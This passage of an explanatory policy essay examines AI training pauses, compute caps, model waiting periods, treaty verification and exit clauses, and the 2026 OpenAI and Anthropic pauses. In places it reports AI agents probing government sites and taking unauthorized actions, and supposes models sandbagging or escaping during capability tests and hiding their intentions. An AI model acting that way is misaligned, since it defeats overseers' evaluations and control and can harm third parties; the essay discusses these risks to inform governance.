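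To enforce the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In one illustration, capabilities research takes up 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. On a separate website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic version of this system would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. They also admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could make it both safer and more useful. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

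An R&D cap covers the small experiments and automated research that a training pause misses, but it allows large runs. A company with a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for a 90-day run, which at 50% utilisation would reach about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 600 times the limit of Scher and colleagues. That would use all the company's capabilities compute for those 90 days, so it would have to choose between the run and its other research. Under a training pause, the company couldn't do the run but could use all its chips for the other research.

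Larsen and Dean's estimate depends on a shortage of compute slowing research down. The 2025 study of 36 innovations gives some reason to doubt that it would, since many of them needed few chips. But testing whether a method still works at a large scale can take far more compute than inventing it, and the study mostly didn't cover that stage. If the cap applied only to the largest developers, as it does in California's SB 27, it would restrict open research less than the treaty would. Universities could carry on as before, and companies could use whatever the universities published.

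### Making new models wait

A waiting period keeps a new model out of AI research for some time after training. It is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei includes a speed limit of this kind among five principles for legislation and proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests about nine months.

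annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule could operate. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, which starts the clock. Until the period ends, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might be 10 days at first and rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a newly trained model could counter a harmful one that was already causing damage. Training continues throughout. annawang considered blocking it but decided that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

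A waiting period is therefore almost the reverse of a training pause. Companies may train models of any size, but they can't immediately use those models to speed up their own research.

The projected delays are modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that the wait took effect in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a longer delay for superintelligence, which comes later. They explain that the delay is still short because researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

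| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, the version Anthropic has adopted | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
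| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% R&D compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The six-week postponement gains so little time because research continues in the meantime. The company can use the chips for experiments, and when the run starts it benefits from six more weeks of improvements in methods. With *g* = 3, those weeks alone make the run worth about 13% more. This is also the objection to a training pause, but the figure of two or three days is weak evidence of how much time a real pause would gain. A pause would stop every run above the limit at every covered company for as long as it was in force, and none of the estimates in the table is for a rule like that.

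In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more in the long run. Politics aside, they would use both, as SB 27 would from April 2027. Lifland and colleagues explain that during SB 27's waiting period, a company could still train the new model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security.

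Both instruments need reliable information about what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. A training pause has the same weakness, so anyone who opposes a pause because companies could hide their runs should be equally worried about hidden research under a cap.

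### The model behind the delay estimates

All the estimates in the table come from the AI Futures Project or from other people's use of its model. The model is based on effective compute, which is roughly actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. This is the same multiplication as in L × gᵗ, except that *g* changes over time, because better AI speeds up research, which improves the methods and so leads to better AI. Researchers test a policy by running the model with and without it and comparing the dates at which AI reaches some milestone.

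The first milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group originally estimated how much effective compute this would take from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what task length would be enough to replace the engineers, or whether any finite length would be. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which leads to vastly different forecasts.

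The group now prefers to start from how much AI speeds up the engineers' work. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The group estimates how long this gain takes to double and extends the trend until it reaches the level of the first milestone. This is closer to what the group wants to know, but it still assumes that a recent trend will continue into a period when AI does most of the work.

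Errors in the dates matter less for estimating a delay than for making a forecast, because an error that moves both dates by the same amount cancels out. Errors about how research responds to a policy can still distort the estimated delay. For example, if experiments need less compute than the model assumes, the model will exaggerate the effect of a cap. Lifland stresses that his figures for waiting periods are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions. Larsen and Dean published their proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail". Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their results aren't an independent check.

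## Settling who is bound, when the halt starts and how it ends

A compute limit can work as a rule only if it also specifies whom it binds, when it begins, who checks compliance and how it ends.

### One company, one country or many

A pause could bind one company, one country, the United States and China together, or every state with large clusters of AI chips. Most advocates reject a pause in which one company or country stops while its rivals continue. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

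The researcher Carl Shulman says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that the companies most likely to pause alone are also the ones most worried about the danger. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. If only their companies paused, Shulman says, the least concerned companies would gain influence. He expects the same between countries, especially if the pause covered large training runs but not the building of chip factories and data centres.

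Some people would accept a unilateral pause anyway, including supporters of a surgical pause, as well as Lifland, who hopes an early American halt would lead China to negotiate.

Opponents think that countries outside a pause would undermine even a large coalition. *Pause For Thought* lists Nora Belrose's predictions. Illegal laboratories in pausing countries would secretly rent chips abroad. The least cautious researchers would join foreign companies, some of them by working remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead, and their progress would set a deadline for ending the pause. *We're Not Ready*, which argues that the world is unprepared for dangerous models, raises a related worry that campaigning for a full pause might produce only a "partial pause", required in some countries and not in others.

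Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. A foreign company could still rent chips in a member country, but inspectors would monitor those chips. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each country would have to stop its part of the work. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

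None of this would do much about a non-member with its own chips and chip industry. China is the obvious case, so Scher and colleagues treat both China and the United States as essential. They think the two together could attract or pressure nearly everyone else, but they admit that neither government is currently willing to sign.

### Starting now or waiting for a trigger

A pause can start immediately or on a set date. The parties can also agree in advance to a conditional pause, which begins only if a stated event or finding occurs. An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued for this approach in the 2023 debate. In one example, evaluators would test whether a company's model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. If the model could do 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability, the company would have to stop improving its models until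 it could show that they wouldn't cause the harm in question.

The researcher thought that a later pause would let safety researchers work with stronger models and might last longer, because people would be more willing to stop once they had clear evidence of danger. It would also be easier to agree on, because most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and a conditional pause doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing. The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game.

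Shulman also thinks a pause would do more good later. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research, which is also when he thinks an AI takeover becomes a real threat. He thinks two years for safety work at that point, instead of two months, could make a huge difference. He worries that an early voluntary pause would use up the opportunity for a later one, so he didn't support the 2023 letter. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers.

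The main reply is that everyone may miss the trigger. Scher and colleagues point out that by the time a test reveals dangerous abilities, the dangerous model already exists. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on the test, or escape during it. Even an accurate result can go out of date, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. The researcher's answer was to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, for example when a model passes ten or more of the evaluators' tasks. But lowering the trigger makes a conditional pause more like an immediate one.

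Manheim said in the debate that arms control treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that waited for the alarm before starting talks would be far too late. This is a strong argument for negotiating now, but it doesn't show that the halt has to start now, because countries could sign a treaty, register their chips and train inspectors while large runs continued.

Shulman's argument may also support an early pause more than it used to. METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, which suggests that the period he wanted to save the pause for has begun or is close. Someone who agrees with him about timing could reasonably want a halt now.

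A conditional pause has to specify the test, who runs it, how soon the halt follows, and who has to stop. If only the company whose model fails has to pause, its rivals can continue, and the result is another unilateral pause. A better clause would make one company's failed test trigger a compute limit for everyone. That would tie the pause to capability, which people care about, while setting the limit in FLOP, which inspectors can check.

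### Inspecting chips and changing the limit

A promise is the weakest form of enforcement. A national law with fines is stronger but works mainly within one country's borders. Under the kind of treaty Finke considers, members can't shut down each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is much more intrusive.

Under the proposal from Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a facility open to inspectors. It would also submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Private owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Moving chips after that would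 require 14 days' notice and approval. Scher and colleagues admit that gathering all the chips could take a while, since some of the data centres needed to hold them may not exist yet.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China is developing its own supply chain, which would make tracking harder. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

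Inspectors would check what the chips in the declared facilities were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slower connections between chips, because training needs much faster ones than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely reported their own activity would reduce the need for inspectors on site, but Scher and colleagues expect those to take another two to five years to develop.

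For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval before training started. The developer could use only training techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

The draft relies on national intelligence services and whistleblowers to find undeclared chips, and members would offer whistleblowers asylum. It also provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. A country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

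An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Read literally, this lets either country veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its spies and all the data that inspectors had collected, and would probably treat a refusal as suspicious. But the veto is a serious gap in a treaty meant to reassure these two countries about each other, and a better draft would take away the inspected country's vote.

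A separate body of technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the inspections and propose changes to the compute limits. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. For example, the limit could fall within a day if someone discovered a way to train dangerous models with much less compute. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

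A country accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, including those of a non-member. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. Only members would have promised not to retaliate, so Belrose's warning that a pause could lead to war applies most directly to attacks on non-members.

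Three of the treaty's four drafters, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, have also written about building the means to halt AI before deciding to do so. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outlines technical measures that would let governments jointly stop dangerous AI activities, including deployment as well as development, so it covers more than a training pause. It presents the measures as a foundation for various plans. Supporters of a conditional pause have particular reason to want them, because if the trigger came during a crisis, governments might not have 120 days to register chips, let alone years to develop secure ones.

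### Whether a temporary pause would end

A pause can end on a fixed date, when AI meets a safety criterion, or when the parties decide not to renew it. Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who helped to draft the treaty) argued in 2023 that a pause might not end when its supporters expected. He was concerned about an indefinite pause, and put the chance of one at 10% to 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions, not necessarily permanent, that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. His estimate covers every way such restrictions could come about, so it isn't the chance that a temporary pause would become indefinite.

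His best example of a temporary measure that grew is Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Similarly, a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and nobody knows whether countries will ever lift their bans on human cloning. Strict regulation can have the same effect without a formal ban. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990.

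Barnett also listed moratoriums that ended quickly, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Either outcome is therefore possible, but the examples are too few and too varied to estimate how likely each is.

Barnett had separate reasons to expect an AI pause to drag on. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, partly because it might hide its intentions, so a pause that required proof could last for decades. People worried about their jobs might fight to keep the pause in place. As training got cheaper, governments would need ever more surveillance to enforce it, which he feared would lead to a global police state. He was much less sure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

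Manheim accepted part of this. *Pause For Thought* quotes his comments after the debate, in which he was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. He also wanted permanent rules against dangerous systems, so he did not consider an indefinite restriction to be necessarily a failure.

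His reply works only if people come to agree that the danger has passed. Germans never agreed on that about nuclear power, and people could easily fail to agree on it about AI. Scott Alexander thought a pause was more likely to collapse, because ordinary people wouldn't accept limits on their laptops. This only partly reassured him, because California has blocked most new housing without a police state.

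### Choosing an exit

Finke compares ways to end or relax a compute limit. He reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most specify only how long they last or how a country can leave. He rates each option on how accurately it reflects the real risk, how easily members could verify that it had been met, and how much freedom it leaves them. He considers accuracy the most important.

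| Exit option | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
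| Conditions that members set later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending a pause, but it is hard to write into a clause. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A pause that ended after the first result would have ended too early.

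An absence of incidents is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the permitted models are fairly safe. And someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose. A global project would let members develop AI together under shared rules, but if the exit clause required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty of unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record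 of solving problems in controlling AI, there is a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse exist.

These proposals differ most in what happens if members can't agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stay in force, because changing it requires the Council's consensus, while Finke's agreement would expire. Anyone who shares Barnett's worry should prefer expiry by default, but those who think ending a pause too early could be fatal should prefer an agreement that continues.

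Members may also want to leave early. Finke would allow withdrawal after extraordinary events, such as a non-member suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. He would require four months' notice, which is the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over its chip clusters or permanently disable them. This is much safer for the other members if the country complies, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

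### What builds up during a pause

Compute overhang is the stock of chips and better methods that accumulates during a halt and could produce a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose the largest training runs would normally grow four- to fivefold a year, as they have recently, and that companies keep buying chips at the same pace through a two-year pause. When the pause ended, they could start runs 16 to 25 times larger than the biggest before it. If methods had also improved threefold a year, those runs would be equivalent to runs 144 to 225 times larger using the old methods. Researchers and governments would have had no experience with models of intermediate capability.

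That is close to the worst case. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. In one, companies quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays AI by two years. The outcome would probably be in between, because companies learn from each generation of models how to train the next. For example, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause if investors lost interest, although they would still need many for inference.

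The overhang matters only if companies evade the limit or the limit ends suddenly. A fixed end date makes a sudden end likely, and Finke notes that developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing for that date. A safety criterion can have the same effect if meeting it lifts the whole limit at once. The limit could also end suddenly if a court struck it down or a government repealed it after a rival country's breakthrough.

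AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually, or replacing it with safety tests for large runs. A limit that rose tenfold a year from 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years to reach 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, and evaluators could test the models at each stage. A gradual rise would also ease Barnett's worry that governments would keep extending the pause for fear of a sudden jump. Belrose's objection would still apply, because a coalition whose rivals were catching up would be under pressure to lift the limit all at once.

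Drafters can also limit the overhang itself. The treaty draft restricts research into better methods and lets the Executive Council cap yearly AI chip production. A pause that covers only training does neither, so it depends more on a gradual exit.

### A model definition

The definition below illustrates how to fill every clause and is not a recommendation. It takes its compute limits from Scher and colleagues and its length from Finke. It starts only when the United States and China have both ratified it, and it relaxes by default. Someone who preferred a capability trigger or an unlimited term could replace the relevant sentence and keep the rest.

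> As an illustration, suppose a pause begins 120 days after the United States and China ratify it, and binds every state that joins and everyone in its jurisdiction. No one may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, or more than 10²³ FLOP in total to train a pre-pause model further. Compute used at any stage counts toward these limits, including compute for generating training data, no matter who supplies it. Members declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, admit inspectors, and deny chips to violators. A joint technical body may lower the limits, unless the United States or China vetoes the change within thirty days. After five years the limits rise tenfold each year, unless two-thirds of members vote to hold them for two more years.

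## Judging whether a company's announced pause fits the definition

A single company can carry out a training pause, as defined here, without a treaty or a law. It would have to name a compute threshold in FLOP and do no training runs above it, for any model, until the pause ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced halts or delays in 2026 that people called pauses. Some of these did stop training, but neither OpenAI in August nor Anthropic in November named a threshold.

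### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

The announcement covers two separate measures. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it made its research systems more secure, and had since resumed it. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI was doing smaller runs to see how the models behaved. It wanted more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as intended) before starting the large run, but it gave no date and no test that the evidence had to pass.

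Both measures count as halts to training because the working definition includes post-training. Manheim expected less of a voluntary pause, which he thought would only delay releases. But OpenAI did not mention pre-training, so the announcement doesn't rule out that it started a pre-training run of any size during the two weeks. "Largest planned" also only compares the run with OpenAI's other plans. If the run on hold would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, one of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have gone ahead.

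OpenAI had already restricted Astra on 7 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet new security requirements. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these steps followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first written in 2023 that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. This resembles a conditional pause, because OpenAI had chosen the trigger in advance, but the trigger led to tighter security rather than a full halt. Some Astra training continued in secure environments, and by early September the company had begun releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, as Fortune (2026) reported.

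OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models received 59.2% less chip capacity. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models were already using about three times as much capacity as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers switched to work that the new rules didn't cover. The restrictions it had imposed on 20 July, after the Hugging Face incident, had a larger effect, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

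A training pause would also let a company move its chips to other work, so moving them doesn't by itself disqualify OpenAI's measures. But a training pause would require every replacement training run to stay below the compute threshold, and OpenAI announced no such limit for its other models.

In September, OpenAI paused again after further incidents with its AI agents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again. This broader pause covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference with the latest models, while ChatGPT and other customer services kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved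 in one incident and planned a new one with more alignment work.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the new terms were tighter security and no internet access during frontier training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. If that is right, OpenAI announced the pause five days after it began and announced its end about three weeks after training restarted.

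### How headlines described the August pause

News outlets used verbs that suggest quite different policies. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) implies that all training on one model had stopped, although some Astra training continued. *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (TechSpot, 2026) implies that the company's overall progress had slowed, which is possible but hard to establish because so much computing moved to other models. TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) uses "slowing down" in the headline and "paused" in the summary below it.

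ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) usefully includes "some" in its headline, but its first sentence says OpenAI "would pause" training, as though the two weeks were still to come. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* has the most accurate headline for the situation on 18 August, because only the large run remained on hold.

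OpenAI's wording varied too. It put "pacing" in the title of its announcement, used "pause" for the two weeks, and wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". In its newsletter, it said it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. Each description is defensible because the company did several things at once. But someone who read only "halts" would have been surprised to see Astra released within weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026) in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

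### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training and releases, "but neither is stopping".

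The November measure differed because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would postpone the run further if necessary. The delay did not affect models already on sale. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including alignment.

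The delay applied to one run that had not started, the pre-training of Anthropic's next model. Anthropic could continue post-training and small experiments. The delayed run would probably have been very large, so Anthropic may have stayed below a fairly high compute limit in those weeks. But it had not promised to limit the size of its other runs, and it could have changed its plans at any time.

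Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly a ninth to a quarter of that 6-to-12-month lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because a company can give up weeks of its commercial lead on one model while its research, and everyone else's, continues.

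Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Like other waiting periods, this isn't a training pause, because it allows training runs of any size. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks even 14 days would help, by preventing the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends, and by giving people time to study the model first.

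### Whether Amodei contradicted himself

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" a training run in the same essay in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent, since a company can postpone one run while its CEO opposes pausing AI development as a whole. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), makes them look contradictory by describing the delay as a pause, a word Amodei didn't use for it.

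His reasons for rejecting a pause apply only partly to a training pause. The first is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a strong objection to a halt that leaves China out, but the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires China to take part. The second is that AI has great benefits. A compute limit would delay new benefits, but people could keep using existing models. The third is that he believes companies can build AI safely, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So his sentence leaves unclear whether he would want a compute limit that bound China and that inspectors could check, though "infeasible" suggests he doubts anyone could arrange one.

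The essay is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the company's view that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Anthropic also planned to help build the systems a credible slowdown or pause would need. In November, Amodei wrote that he "continue[d]" to think pausing was infeasible and undesirable, so he presumably thought so in June too.

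One explanation is that Anthropic wants governments to be able to pause in an emergency but doesn't want them to pause now. Building the necessary systems would also make a pause more feasible. Anthropic's June statement was about a temporary pause, whereas Amodei did not specify a length. This reading is plausible, but it doesn't explain what would make Anthropic want a pause. The only condition Amodei gave was a loss of confidence that anyone could build AI safely.

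Anthropic had a more specific condition until February, when it withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. Its revised policy still provides for delays when Anthropic leads its rivals and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The company may resume once it has such an argument or has used up the lead, much as in a surgical pause.

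The old commitment was closer to a conditional pause than the November delay, because outsiders knew in advance what was supposed to trigger it. But Anthropic says it actually carried out the delay.

### Whether a company should stop alone

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic has offered far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He had previously taken Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h, but after reading the new essay he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

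Häggström calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it. He calls this optimistic, because it assumes that nothing improves during each wait and that there will be as many as six generations. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days supports his doubt about the first assumption, although it measures the delay to superintelligence. Häggström also criticises Amodei for wanting a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days while not adopting that wait himself unless competitors do the same.

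Lifland, who wants an early halt and a deal with China, called the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He doubts that a domestic slowdown would give researchers enough time to learn to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety work.

Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company at or near the front adopts a safety practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. If Anthropic stopped, it would presumably lose some of this influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks its influence on safety doesn't justify encouraging the race.

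A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used numbers to illustrate the case for continuing. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone. This conclusion depends on trusting Anthropic's advantage and assumes its rivals wouldn't also stop or slow down in response.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which a company stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no other company follows. Irving would let the company define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, because that is easier than agreeing on a common definition. His version needs no FLOP figure, so it is less exact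 than the working definition. OpenAI's August measures and Anthropic's November delay still fall short of it, because neither company announced a stop to all its frontier training.

### What is missing and how to check the rest

| Case | Activity stopped | Size limit | Who is bound | Enforcement | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | None | OpenAI | Company's own decision | After two weeks |
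| OpenAI's largest run | One planned reinforcement-learning run | "Largest planned", with no figure | OpenAI | Company's own decision | When it has more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference with the latest models | None reported | OpenAI | Company's own decision | Reportedly 1 October, with new security controls |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Some training of unreleased models | None reported | Anthropic | Company's own decision | After several weeks |
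| Anthropic's November delay | Start of pre-training for one model | None | Anthropic | Company's own decision | January 2027 or later |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | None | Anthropic | Company's own decision | 14 days after each model's training |

The missing size limit would be the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic could have turned its delay into a training pause by adding that it would do no training runs above, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP before a certain date. A condition for resuming that outsiders could apply would be harder to write. OpenAI's "more evidence of alignment" and Anthropic's "higher standard" of safety both leave the company to judge whether it has met the condition. Nobody outside either company could make it keep to its announcement.

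Some readers doubted that the pauses were real. According to 刘, people asked what evidence outsiders would see, and whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Nobody offered evidence of deception, but outsiders can't rule it out from the announcements alone.

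A delay is especially hard to check because outsiders have to compare it with a plan that only the company has seen. An observer would need Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision and records of what its chips were running between November and January. To check OpenAI's hold, the observer would need the planned compute of the large run and the actual compute of every run since, to confirm that OpenAI hadn't replaced the large run with several smaller ones on the same model. To check the 14-day wait, the observer would need the date each model finished training and logs of which models Anthropic's researchers were using.

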